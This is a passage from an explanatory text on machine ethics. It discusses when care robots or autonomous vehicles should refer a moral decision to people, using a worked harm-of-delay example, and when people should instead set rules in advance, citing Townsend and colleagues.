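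Whether to refer a case depends partly on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a care robot's patient refuses her medicine, and a nurse can respond in ten minutes. If the nurse's decision would probably prevent 4 points of harm and each minute of waiting does 0.1 points, the robot should ask, because the delay does only 1 point of harm. If each minute does 2 points, the delay does 20 points of harm, and the robot should act at once. Scoring these harms also requires weights, but when the delay does little harm, people with quite different weights could agree that the robot should ask.

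Referral lets local people apply local values, but the machine's choice of whom to ask is not neutral. Asking a patient rather than her relatives, for example, treats the decision as hers rather than the family's. The people asked may also disagree, so they would still need a vote or some other way to decide.

There is no time to consult anyone when a vehicle is about to crash. A passenger who suddenly received control would be responsible for the decision without having enough time to make it. People can instead decide in advance, as Townsend and colleagues propose for care robots. The people involved consider the conflict between autonomy and preventing harm, and programmers turn their choice into rules with exceptions. For example, a robot might respect a refusal of medicine unless the medicine is critical. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the resulting choices are morally correct.

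Deciding in advance gives people time to think and leaves the moral choice to them. But once they have decided, the machine again has a rule to follow, and it will apply that rule to situations they did not foresee. For a vehicle sold in many countries, they would also have to decide whether to use one rule everywhere or let each country write its own.
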